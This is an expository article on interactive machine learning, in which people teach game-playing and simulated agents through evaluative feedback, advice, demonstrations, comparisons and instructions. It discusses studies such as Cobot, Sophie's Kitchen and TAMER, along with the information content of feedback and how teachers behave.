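# Interactive machine learning: teaching game-playing and simulated agents during training

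## What interactive machine learning is and how it differs from automatic learning

In interactive machine learning, a person watches a program learn and guides it during training. The person may score the program's behaviour, advise it, demonstrate the task, correct a mistake or say which of two attempts was better. A program that plays a game or acts in a simulated world is called an agent, and the person guiding it is its teacher. The same agent could also learn automatically, from only the points the game awards.

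### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes the state of the game and picks an action. In a maze, the state is the agent's own position; in Pac-Man, it also includes the positions of the ghosts. The game returns a new state and a number, the environment reward, which may be zero at almost every step. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single match. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward.

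Researchers usually write this loop down as a Markov decision process. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives one step later is worth nine tenths as much, and a point that arrives nine steps later about 0.39. The value of an action is the expected discounted reward that follows it:

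Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for taking action a in state s, the later terms are the rewards that come if the agent follows its policy from then on, and E is the average over chance. An agent that knew these values for the best policy could just pick the action with the highest value in each state, but it has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard method, does this after every step by moving its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A reward therefore first affects the estimate for the state where the agent earned it, and later updates carry the effect back to the states that led there.

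To find good actions, the agent must sometimes try actions of unknown value (exploration) instead of those that already work (exploitation). When it receives a reward, it must also determine which earlier actions led to that reward, a problem called credit assignment. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, call credit assignment the principal challenge for agents that learn from environment reward. It is particularly hard when the only informative reward comes at the end of the task.

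Supervised learning avoids that problem because every example comes with its answer, such as the label for a picture or the action a good player took in a game state. The program adjusts a function until its outputs match the answers. The function is often a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and it is useful because it also gives sensible outputs for inputs outside the examples. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of function when a game has too many states to list in a table. Interactive teaching combines the two kinds of learning, since a teacher's verdict on an action can serve as a label for that action.

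### A corridor with and without a teacher

A game could consist of a corridor ten steps long, with cells numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 0, where it can only go forward. In every other cell, it goes forward or back with equal probability. The game gives one point when the agent reaches cell 10 and nothing before that.

Let d(k) be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from cell k to cell k+1 for the first time. At cell 0, d(0) = 1. From any later cell, the agent's first step takes it back to cell k−1 half the time, and it must then return to cell k and try again. So d(k) = 1 + ½[d(k−1) + d(k)], which simplifies to d(k) = d(k−1) + 2. The averages are 1, 3, 5, and so on up to 19, which add up to 100. Doubling the corridor's length would quadruple this total.

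During those hundred steps, the environment reward is the same whichever direction the agent moves. When the agent earns its first point, tabular Q-learning adds value only to the last move, from cell 9 to cell 10. The earlier moves gain value in later episodes.

A teacher watching the agent can signal approval on its first step and disapproval the first time it turns back. Suppose the agent keeps a separate record for each cell, repeating moves the teacher approved of there and avoiding those the teacher disapproved of. It then makes at most one wrong move in each of the nine cells where it has a choice. Each wrong move adds two steps, one back and one to return. The agent reaches the end in at most 28 steps, or 19 on average if it chooses its first move in each cell at random. From the second episode on, it takes ten steps.

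The example favors the teacher because the right direction is obvious, the teacher never errs, and the agent waits for feedback before it moves again. Drawing on their own experience and studies of human response times, Knox and Stone judged that a person can label a particular action when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. The example also slightly understates automatic learning, because the figure of 100 comes from random movement, not from reinforcement learning as such. A random explorer that tended to keep its last direction would arrive sooner. A designer can also subtract a point for every step, as in the simplest grid world that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe, which gives the agent a signal from the first step without a teacher. But that signal is the same for a step forward and a step back, while a teacher can tell them apart by seeing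 where the corridor leads.

### Where the border runs

The term "interactive machine learning" comes from image processing, not games. In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), Fails and Olsen proposed a model in which users train a classifier, view its classifications and correct them. Their tool, Crayons, let a designer mark a few pixels of a photograph as skin or background, trained a classifier on those marks and showed how it classified the whole image. In one example, the first classifier labeled too much of a hand as background. After the designer marked more of the hand, the next classifier found most of the skin but also included some background, which one more round of marking corrected. In classical machine learning, training time hardly mattered unless it ran to too many days, but Crayons needed to train much faster. In a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, Olsen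 said the full cycle of annotating, training and seeing the result took four to five seconds for many problems.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes interactive machine learning as a process in which updates to the model are rapid (they follow the user's input at once), focused (they change one aspect of the model) and incremental (each change is small). It contrasts this with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures, met with biochemists to hear what was wrong with the groups, adjusted the parameters, and met again. People were involved in that loop too, but each cycle was very slow. W. Bradley Knox, teaching a course at MIT in 2013, set two conditions in *Interactive Machine Learning*: a person must be in a tight learning loop and must intend the input to teach. Credit card fraud detection doesn't qualify because, although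 people may well teach the system, they don't do so in a tight loop.

For someone looking at a particular agent, these definitions come down to four questions:

- Who supplies the signal, a person or a program?
- Does the signal arrive while the agent is still learning?
- How long does the agent take to show the effect of a signal?
- Does the teacher change what they do in response to the learner?

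How the teacher responds to the agent is easy to overlook, but it matters most for interpreting the data. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent's way of asking affects the teacher's answer, the answer becomes training data, and the data shape what the agent does next. The teacher can also learn from this process, sometimes more than the program does. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who, while training a gesture recogniser, discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

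In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) deliberately removed the feedback loop between teacher and learner. They showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help, but the participants could not intervene. The researchers reasoned that teachers in a live session adjust their feedback to compensate for the learner's flaws, so a record of the session does not show how those people would otherwise teach. Even if that is true, an agent in live training still has to learn from the adjusted feedback.

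A reward function written in advance is a common borderline case. The agent receives rewards from it during training, but a person decided what to reward before seeing any of the agent's behaviour. Amershi and colleagues make the same distinction between reward that a user gives as feedback and reward from a function that an expert defined beforehand. The distinction is not sharp in practice. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe reward design as an iterative process in which designers repeatedly evaluate and adjust the function. A designer who trains an agent overnight, watches it play in the morning and rewrites the function is also interacting with the learner, though slowly, and Knox concedes that much of applied machine learning is interactive anyway. But this designer cannot correct an error until the agent has trained on it all night.

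Learning from a fixed dataset of recorded play is not interactive, even if a person recorded the play to teach the agent, because the recording ended before the learning began. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes its field from this arrangement, in which people demonstrate and robots then learn in isolation. The same recordings become part of interactive learning once the player watches the trained agent, sees where it fails and records more play for those situations.

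A person can also control an agent after training. A player or designer picks a style of play, a goal or a level of difficulty for an agent whose policy is already complete, as with Sony's coachable agents in commercial games. However responsive such an agent may feel, this is not interactive learning, because the choice changes what the agent does but not what it has learned.

### What people hoped to gain

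Knox and Stone drew up their list of expected benefits in the paper that introduced TAMER, an agent that learns to predict its teacher's approval and acts on the prediction. They expected four things of teaching by live approval and disapproval:

1. The agent needs fewer trials to reach a "good" policy.
2. The agent can learn where nobody has coded a reward function.
3. Lay people can teach the policy that they prefer, and can change their minds about it.
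4. Agents can learn in more complex domains than automatic learning allows.

These claims need to be tested, and Knox and Stone's paper took up only the first three. In two test domains, their taught agents reached a good policy sooner than effective automatic learners did. But Knox and Stone expected the information that the teacher provides to limit the agent's performance, so an agent that learns faster at first may still have a lower ceiling. Fewer trials also don't mean fewer hours of human attention, because an automatic agent in a simulator can run through thousands of episodes unattended. Saving trials is worth a teacher's time only where trials are expensive, as in Knox and Stone's example of a car that should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers.

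An agent can learn without a coded reward, but an experimenter still needs a predefined performance metric to tell whether the teaching worked. In this formulation of the problem, the teacher also understands that metric before teaching begins.

Baraka and colleagues expect quicker learning, behaviour closer to what people want, and safer exploration, since a person can step in before a catastrophic failure. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest that arguably any reinforcement learning algorithm finds a high-reward policy faster once it includes human knowledge. That seems hasty given the experiments in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), in which people interactively adjusted the features used by a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. On average the changes did not improve the program, and they may have hurt its performance on new texts. The same problem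 could arise with game-playing agents, because a person responding to rapid feedback fixes whatever is on the screen, and a local fix can do damage elsewhere.

### Why games, and the first trainable agents

Games and simulations suit this research because a simulated crash does no damage and the game's own score measures success independently of the teacher's opinion. Experimenters can also slow the simulation when a teacher cannot keep up, although Knox and Stone warn that this may change the character of the task. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi find that grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square, are popular because experiments on so few states run fast and the teachers need no special knowledge. Experimenters can also reduce Pac-Man to a manageable number of states, while a clone of Super Mario Bros. has many more. A result from a grid world is therefore weak evidence about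 a large game, where the teacher will never see most of the states that the agent can reach.

The early trainable agents were built for entertainment, and several were simulated or robotic dogs. Their makers borrowed clicker training from animal trainers, who pair the sound of a clicker with a reward until the click alone works as a reward. The trainer then clicks at the moment the animal does something right, but has no signal for wrong actions. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, 2002) combined such insights from animal training with reinforcement learning so that a simulated character could learn in real time. *Sequence Learning by Backward Chaining in Synthetic Characters* later described a virtual dog that could learn sequences of actions from a handful of examples, rather than only single actions on command. These dogs are hard to use as evidence because,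 as Knox and Stone point out, neither Blumberg's simulated dog nor a robotic one by Kaplan and colleagues was evaluated with an explicit performance measure.

Cobot, which is much better documented, was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text world dating from 1990 where users walked between rooms, talked and acted by typing verbs. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) explain in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that they chose this setting because sensing and acting are far easier to build there than on a robot, and because its users were already inclined to play with programmed objects. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the busy Living Room.

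*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an agent of the same name that chose one of nine actions every few minutes: stay silent, raise a conversation topic (four versions), start a word game called a roll call (two versions), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone could respond with the verbs "reward" and "punish". Ordinary verbs such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, but with less weight. Cobot applied any feedback it received before its next action to the current one, and the learning algorithm passed some of it back to earlier actions.

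It also learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of the users present. Isbell and colleagues wanted to prevent a few enthusiasts from dictating its behaviour to everyone else. They also needed it to learn quickly enough for people to notice an effect, since users who saw none would soon stop trying to teach it.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of this kind and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most users the learned policy stayed close to chance. One user gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. Cobot's policy for that user chose roll calls with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 by chance, and its behaviour shifted towards them whenever that user came into the room.

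Yet the average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months, partly because users gave less feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. Isbell and colleagues therefore judged the learning by comparing what each user had rewarded with what Cobot then did in that user's presence.

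## Choosing what the teacher gives the agent

Cobot's users could only approve or disapprove of its past actions. A teacher can also name the right move, play a round for the agent, or write a rule for it. Each form of teaching requires a different skill and conveys a different amount of information, so the choice depends on the teacher as much as on the game.

### Seven ways to teach one move

In a game of hide-and-seek, the agent is the seeker and can move in eight directions. It reaches a junction and turns left into a dead end, while the hider is down the passage to the right. The teacher can see the whole map.

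To give evaluative feedback, the teacher presses a key for "wrong" as the seeker turns left. The teacher only has to judge the move, but must watch constantly and press in time. The seeker learns that left was a mistake, but not which of the other seven directions was correct. A preference comparison also requires only judgement. The teacher watches two recorded clips, one in which the seeker enters the dead end and one in which it goes right, and picks the better one. Reaction time doesn't matter, but watching two clips takes longer than pressing a key, and the choice doesn't show which move made one clip better.

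To give action advice, the teacher must think ahead and choose a move, such as "go right", before the agent acts. Relative feedback is less demanding. The teacher says "more to the right", which gives the direction of the improvement but not its size. This helps when the agent steers by angle and the teacher can't name the best angle.

To give a demonstration, the teacher must play the seeker well for a whole round, with full attention. This records the teacher's choice at every step. But a good player never enters the dead end, so the recording doesn't show how to get out of it. With correction, the seeker keeps control until it wrongly turns left, and then the teacher takes over or supplies the correct move. The teacher still has to watch for errors and know how to fix them, but acts only when the agent makes one.

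Finally, the teacher can say or write an instruction, such as "Don't enter a passage if you can see that it's empty." It takes a moment to give and applies at every junction on the map. But it works only if the teacher can put good play into words and the agent can connect those words to what it observes.

### How much an answer can carry

A choice among N equally likely answers carries log₂ N bits of information. A yes or no therefore carries 1 bit, and a choice among eight actions carries 3, as Bignold, Cruz and colleagues also calculate in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A full ranking of four clips has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so it carries log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. A demonstration of twenty moves, each chosen from eight actions, could carry up to 60 bits. An instruction has no such simple limit,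 because the teacher doesn't pick it from a fixed list.

Real teaching falls short of these limits, partly because some answers are more likely than others. If a teacher says yes with probability p, the answer carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which equals 1 only when p is one half. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a good test case. In their virtual workshop, 44 people sorted crates and gave a thumbs up or down on whether a robot kept enough distance. One group answered a prompt at every third delivery, and the other opened the question whenever they liked. Prompted participants gave more answers, 9.2 on average against 5.2, but 93% of theirs were positive, against 78% of the volunteered ones. By the formula, a prompted answer carried at most about 0.37 bits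 and a volunteered one 0.76. That makes roughly 3.4 bits per prompted person and 4.0 per volunteer, so the group that gave fewer answers may have conveyed more.

The volunteered answers also matched people's later ratings of how safe they had felt more closely than the prompted answers did, and mental workload did not credibly differ between the two groups. However, the prompts came just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval, and the robot did not learn from any of the answers. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four people who never gave feedback, although getting no feedback is an obvious risk of waiting for people to volunteer it.

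Errors reduce the information further. If a teacher presses the wrong key one time in ten, a yes or no, each equally likely, drops from 1 bit to 0.53. Advice among eight actions with the same error rate drops from 3 bits to 2.25 if the mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven. Then an adviser could be wrong more than a third of the time and still convey as much as someone who answers yes or no without error. Predictable actions also convey less. When the seeker walks down a straight corridor, the demonstrator's second step forward adds almost nothing to the first.

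### Two taxonomies as tools for choosing

Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, define advice as any signal a teacher can give without performing the task, which excludes demonstration. General advice, such as the rule about empty passages, does not depend on the current state, and the teacher can give it before training. Contextual advice does depend on the current state, and is called guidance if it concerns the next action and feedback if it concerns a past one. Guidance can narrow the options to a few moves, name a single move or set a larger goal, such as "search the east wing". Feedback can be evaluative ("wrong") or corrective ("you should have gone right").

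A designer can apply this scheme by asking whether the teacher can perform the task and whether the lesson applies in every situation. If it doesn't, the next question is whether the teacher can name the right move in time for the agent to use it, or at least afterwards. A teacher who can do none of these things can still judge the agent's behavior.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions of feedback. The last column applies them to the "wrong" key in the hide-and-seek example.

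| Dimension | Options | "Wrong" key |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | evaluate, instruct, describe, none | evaluate |
| Expression form | explicit, implicit (such as a grimace) | explicit |
| Engagement | proactive, reactive (answering a query) | proactive |
| Target relation | absolute, relative to other behaviour | absolute |
| Content level | one instance, a feature, the context | instance |
| Target actuality | observed, hypothetical | observed |
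| Temporal granularity | step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | step |
| Choice set size | binary, discrete, infinite | binary |
| Exclusivity | only signal, one of several | one of several, if the game keeps score |

The table is most useful when a form of teaching almost works, because a designer can change one entry and keep the rest. If teachers press the key too late, they could judge a segment instead of a step. If "wrong" conveys too little, teachers could choose from a scale. A preference comparison differs from the key in three entries because it is reactive, relative and about a segment.

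Metz, Lindner and colleagues expect comparisons to be the most consistent form of feedback and demonstrations to vary a lot, since a demonstrator picks from a vast number of possible sequences. But having so many options also lets a demonstration convey so much information.

### What direct comparisons found

Bignold and colleagues had twenty students teach an agent in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Ten students judged the agent's last action with a yes or no, and ten advised it to go left or right next. All of them heard the solution beforehand and had half a second per step to respond. Both groups chose between two keys, so each response could carry at most 1 bit, but the advisers were about twice as accurate and gave input on more than twice as many steps. They also gave more input per opportunity, though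 with such small groups that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused most of the errors. In Mountain Car, the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so late advice is usually still correct, but a late "no" is applied to a different action from the one the teacher meant. This explanation fits the advisers' own errors, which clustered in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. Advice would probably lose much of its advantage in a maze full of corners.

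*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared relative feedback with yes-or-no labels and demonstrations. In one task, simulated billiards, the agent chose the direction of each shot and earned a point for pocketing a ball. In the other, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Scripted teachers supplied the labels, and a learned model generalised them to new situations to guide the agent's exploration. The results are averages over five runs.

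In billiards, 500 to 1,000 relative labels cut the number of training steps by about a third. Demonstrations did about as well, but yes-or-no feedback needed five times as many labels for the same speedup. In navigation, relative feedback worked with 350 to 500 labels, yes-or-no feedback needed almost ten times as many, and just 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough. Simply heading for the goal worked nearly as well as the demonstrations, which probably explains why so few were needed.

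The information calculation explains part of this. The scripted teacher in billiards said yes only to shots within 5° of the right direction. If an agent shoots at random and only one direction is right, one shot in 36 earns a yes, and the answer carries about 0.18 bits. An answer of "clockwise" or "counterclockwise" carries close to 1 bit, which would explain the fivefold gap. In navigation, where the margin was 20°, the same calculation gives 0.5 bits and predicts a twofold gap, far smaller than the experiment found. The calculation measures how much an answer rules out and doesn't account for how easily a learning program can use it.

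Relative feedback works best for small adjustments. With about 500 labels, the trained robot passed obstacles on the side its teacher preferred in 96% of cases and reached the goal as often as before. In a new environment that required very different routes, feedback that could turn the robot by any angle lowered its success rate from 68% to 61%. A scripted planner with the same freedom raised it to 93%.

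*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly for walking and driving. The researchers generated 10,000 labels of each form: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a group of similar situations) and preferences between descriptions. They trained a reward model on each set. A reward model is a learned function that predicts the teacher's judgement and can stand in for the teacher. Other forms matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive forms generally did best, and descriptions held up better than ratings or comparisons when the researchers added errors. Demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

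No person gave any of these labels, and the same number of labels can take very different amounts of effort. Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 relative labels themselves in under 40 minutes, or less than five seconds each. At that pace, 10,000 would take about 13 hours, whereas 10,000 demonstrations of 50 steps would take half a million moves. The descriptions are even less realistic, since each was the average true reward over a cluster of states, which no human teacher knows. The experiment therefore shows how useful each form of feedback is when the teacher's effort is ignored, and it undermines the idea that comparisons are inherently better.

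There is less evidence on human effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a physical demand score of 3.8 for people answering preference queries and 31.7 for people guiding a robot arm by hand, with twelve people in each group. It found no sign that the queries added mental workload. Using a game controller instead of moving the arm by hand would remove most of the difference in physical demand.

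Combining forms of feedback to offset the weaknesses of each has had mixed results. When Metz, Geiszl and colleagues averaged all six reward models, the combination matched the best single form in one running task but did no better than the average form in a walking task. *MAVRL* (2026) fits a single reward function to several forms at once and reports that this joint learning produces better policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a simpler option, which is to use each form for a different purpose, such as one for the goal and another for safety limits.

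### The interface

A key gives a clear yes or no, while a slider can show degree. A ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits per rating, but only if teachers use all ten points equally. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips without much difficulty, yet some put only a single clip in certain classes. A continuous control gives a value at every step, as in GUIDE, where the teacher hovers a mouse over a scale. If the teacher gets distracted, this control keeps sending the last value, whereas keys send nothing, which the agent may take for approval.

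Pausing the game at each decision prevents late answers, but it interrupts play and isn't practical if other people are in the match. Bignold and colleagues compromised by letting teachers lengthen or shorten the response window. Teachers can also comment on a recording, which they can pause without affecting the game.

The display can also influence the answers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips using the arrow keys, with each clip's score shown above it as a tiebreaker. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip, because high-scoring movement can look clumsy. When a volunteer did use the score to decide, the answer added no information beyond the environment reward, so a designer who wants independent judgements should hide the score.

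Several teachers can supply more labels than one, but they may want different things. Metz, Lindner and colleagues distinguish this disagreement from the inconsistency of a single teacher. Averaging repeated answers reduces inconsistency, but if half the teachers want the seeker to search room by room and half want it to chase noises, averaging may produce a seeker that nobody wanted. Cobot avoided this by learning a separate policy for each user. For a character with one distinctive style, a single teacher is safer.

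The table gives a starting point for common situations.

| Situation | Form to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher recognises bad play but not the remedy, and the game is slow | Evaluative feedback | Late or mostly positive answers |
| The teacher knows the next move, and it rarely changes from step to step | Action advice | Errors at turning points |
| The teacher plays well, and recording is cheap | Demonstration | No examples of recovery from mistakes |
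| The agent plays well except in a few places | Correction | Constant watching |
| Quality shows only over many steps, or play is too fast to judge live | Preference comparison | Many queries, each with little information |
| The agent steers by angle or amount and is nearly right | Relative feedback | Failure where behaviour must change a lot |
| One rule covers many situations, and the agent can interpret language | Instruction | Misread or incomplete rules |

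## How people behave when they teach an agent

The form of teaching determines which signals a teacher can give, but not what the teacher means by them. Early trainable agents mostly fed a person's reward into a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it had come from the game. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal questioned that practice in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) by letting people teach an agent and comparing their behavior with the algorithm's assumptions.

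### Sophie's Kitchen

Their game shows a simulated cook, Sophie, standing between a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake a cake, Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), a doctoral thesis covering this experiment and its follow-ups, lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1, and every other step short of the goal gives a reward of −0.04. Sophie learns by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75.

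The teacher drags the mouse to set a reward from −1 to 1 and releases the button to send it, while the game keeps running. Dragging from an object marks the reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm does not use this mark, which was included only to find out what people wanted to communicate. The researchers told the 18 participants that they could give Sophie feedback but not instructions. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie finished alone. All but one taught Sophie the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people.

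Many participants rewarded actions that Sophie had not taken yet. For eight of them, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards concerned the object that Sophie had last used. Careless clicking could explain this, so the researchers also checked for positive rewards given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie faced it. Both objects start there empty, so such a reward cannot be for a past action and must mean "use this next". Of the 18 participants, 15 gave such rewards. In interviews, many said that they had used object rewards to point to the next object, although others had not understood what these rewards were for. Being able to click on objects may have encouraged pointing, so fewer participants might do it with a plain slider.

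Q-learning cannot represent a reward for a future action. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf, which is a step backwards, and the teacher gives the bowl a reward of 1 to suggest picking it up. If all value estimates are still zero and Sophie's learning rate is 0.3, the reward raises the value of putting back the flour to about 0.3 and does not change the value of picking up the bowl.

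Participants also favored positive rewards, which on average made up 69.8% of the rewards they gave. Most participants already showed this bias in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, which counts against the researchers' first explanation that participants were rewarding Sophie's improvement.

A reinforcement learning agent learns to maximize its discounted sum of rewards, so if people praise it regardless of merit, it can gain more by putting off finishing. Participants gave 0.77 rewards per action on average. If every reward were full-sized, and 69.8% were positive whatever Sophie did, she would gain 0.77 × (0.698 − 0.302) ≈ 0.30 per action, or 0.26 after the step penalty. With a discount factor of 0.75, wandering around the kitchen forever would then be worth about 0.26 / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 1.04, slightly more than the largest reward a teacher can give for a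 finished cake, which is 1. Real participants must have been more selective, since 17 of them ended up with a finished cake.

Why people favored approval is less certain. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people treat the agent as a social being in need of encouragement, and several participants said they expected positive feedback to work better. People may also give up on negative feedback because Sophie shows no immediate reaction to it. The encouragement explanation has some experimental support. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports that in a later experiment, people encouraged the agent less through the evaluation channel when they had a separate button for motivation.

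Participants also gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action or more. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, in which the same action in the same state earns the same reward on average. With these participants, the same action might earn nothing early on and praise later. This timing is also unhelpful because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards.

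Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in how people understood the learner. Participants said they gave more rewards once they realized their feedback was working. Many accurately described Sophie as improving in sudden stages, because a Q-learning agent explores more or less at random and shows what it has learned only after restarting. However, a better agent also does more that deserves approval, so people who prefer approving to disapproving would respond more often anyway. The object-specific rewards are stronger evidence that teachers adapt. Many people tried them at first but stopped, reporting correctly that they didn't seem to work.

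### Guidance, undoing and gaze

The follow-up versions added controls for these habits. In one, people right-click an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. The agent waits 1.5 seconds before each action, and if it receives such a message, it chooses at random among the actions that involve the object. People still give ordinary rewards with the left button, but they can no longer attach them to an object.

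Another version of Sophie responds differently to disapproval. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007) that negative feedback concerns both the past action and what should happen next. After a reward below −0.25, the agent lowers the action's value as usual and also undoes the action if possible, for example by putting down an object it has just picked up. Thomaz tested this version with 97 online players. The table gives averages for players without machine-learning expertise.

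| Version | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Guidance | Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Guidance | Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Guidance | Different states visited | 124 | 63 |
| Undo | Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Undo | Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| Undo | Actions in total | 256 | 224 |

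All the differences are statistically significant except the last (p = 0.095). Thomaz also personally trained 20 agents on a shortened task, giving all of them feedback in the same way and half of them guidance as well. Guidance cut the number of actions by 39%, so its benefit does not depend on players also changing how they give rewards. It may save less of the teacher's time than the table suggests, because pauses of 1.5 seconds add up to about nine minutes over 368 actions. Undoing improved learning, but this doesn't show whether people had been avoiding negative feedback because Sophie seemed to ignore it.

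Thomaz also made the agent's indecision visible. Before acting, Sophie looks for one second at the object involved in each of the actions it currently rates about equally, so a long look around shows that it has no clear favorite. Players who saw this gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more such choices, compared with 36% for players who didn't. The share they gave when Sophie had three or fewer choices fell from 85% to 79%. (Cases with exactly three choices count in both figures.)

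This is weaker evidence than the results for guidance. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction. With a two-tailed test, the rise from 36% to 48% would not quite be significant at the usual 5% level. Sophie also paused longer when it had more options to consider, which gave players more time to help at those moments.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) extended the idea of future-directed reward by redesigning TAMER, an agent that predicts approval, to accept feedback on actions it intends but has not yet taken. If a robot shows what it intends to do, a teacher can disapprove before the action causes damage.

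### When feedback falls off

Thomaz and colleagues had expected their participants to give less feedback over time, as Cobot's users in LambdaMOO had done, but they did not. Sophie's teachers gave 0.77 rewards per action, about fifteen times the rate of Cobot's users. The different trends are compatible, because Sophie's teachers stopped training when they thought they had done enough, at about the point where Cobot's satisfied users began to fall silent. Sophie's teachers also had money at stake and nothing else to do, whereas people visited LambdaMOO to talk to each other. Neither study varied these conditions, so their relative importance is unknown.

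When a teacher gives less feedback over time, an agent that treats silence as a reward of zero can undervalue correct actions. If the agent averages the rewards for each action, an action that earned a 1 and then received no feedback the next nine times has an average of only 0.1, even though the teacher stopped responding because the action was right. An agent that ignores silence avoids this problem but loses any information the silence carried.

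### What silence means

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, used a simple online game to study teachers giving no feedback. A rat approaches a field from one side, and the teacher trains a dog to run to that side and chase the rat off. After each of the dog's actions, the teacher can reward it, punish it or do nothing.

Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions by whether the teacher explicitly responded to correct actions more than half the time, and likewise for incorrect actions. Of 227 sessions by volunteers, 55% were reward-focused, meaning the teacher usually rewarded correct actions and ignored errors. Another 41% were balanced, meaning the teacher usually responded to both. The teacher mostly punished errors and ignored correct actions in only six sessions, and rarely responded at all in three.

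The mix of teaching strategies depends on who is teaching. The researchers recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behavior and ignoring bad is common. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 86% of sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference, nor did having the dog cry after each punishment.

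To interpret silence, Loftin and colleagues use three probabilities. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. Then

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For a strongly reward-focused teacher with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. Silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action, so it amounts to mild disapproval. For a balanced teacher with the same ε and μ₊ = μ₋ = 0.1, silence follows 10% of both correct and wrong actions, so it gives no information about whether an action was correct.

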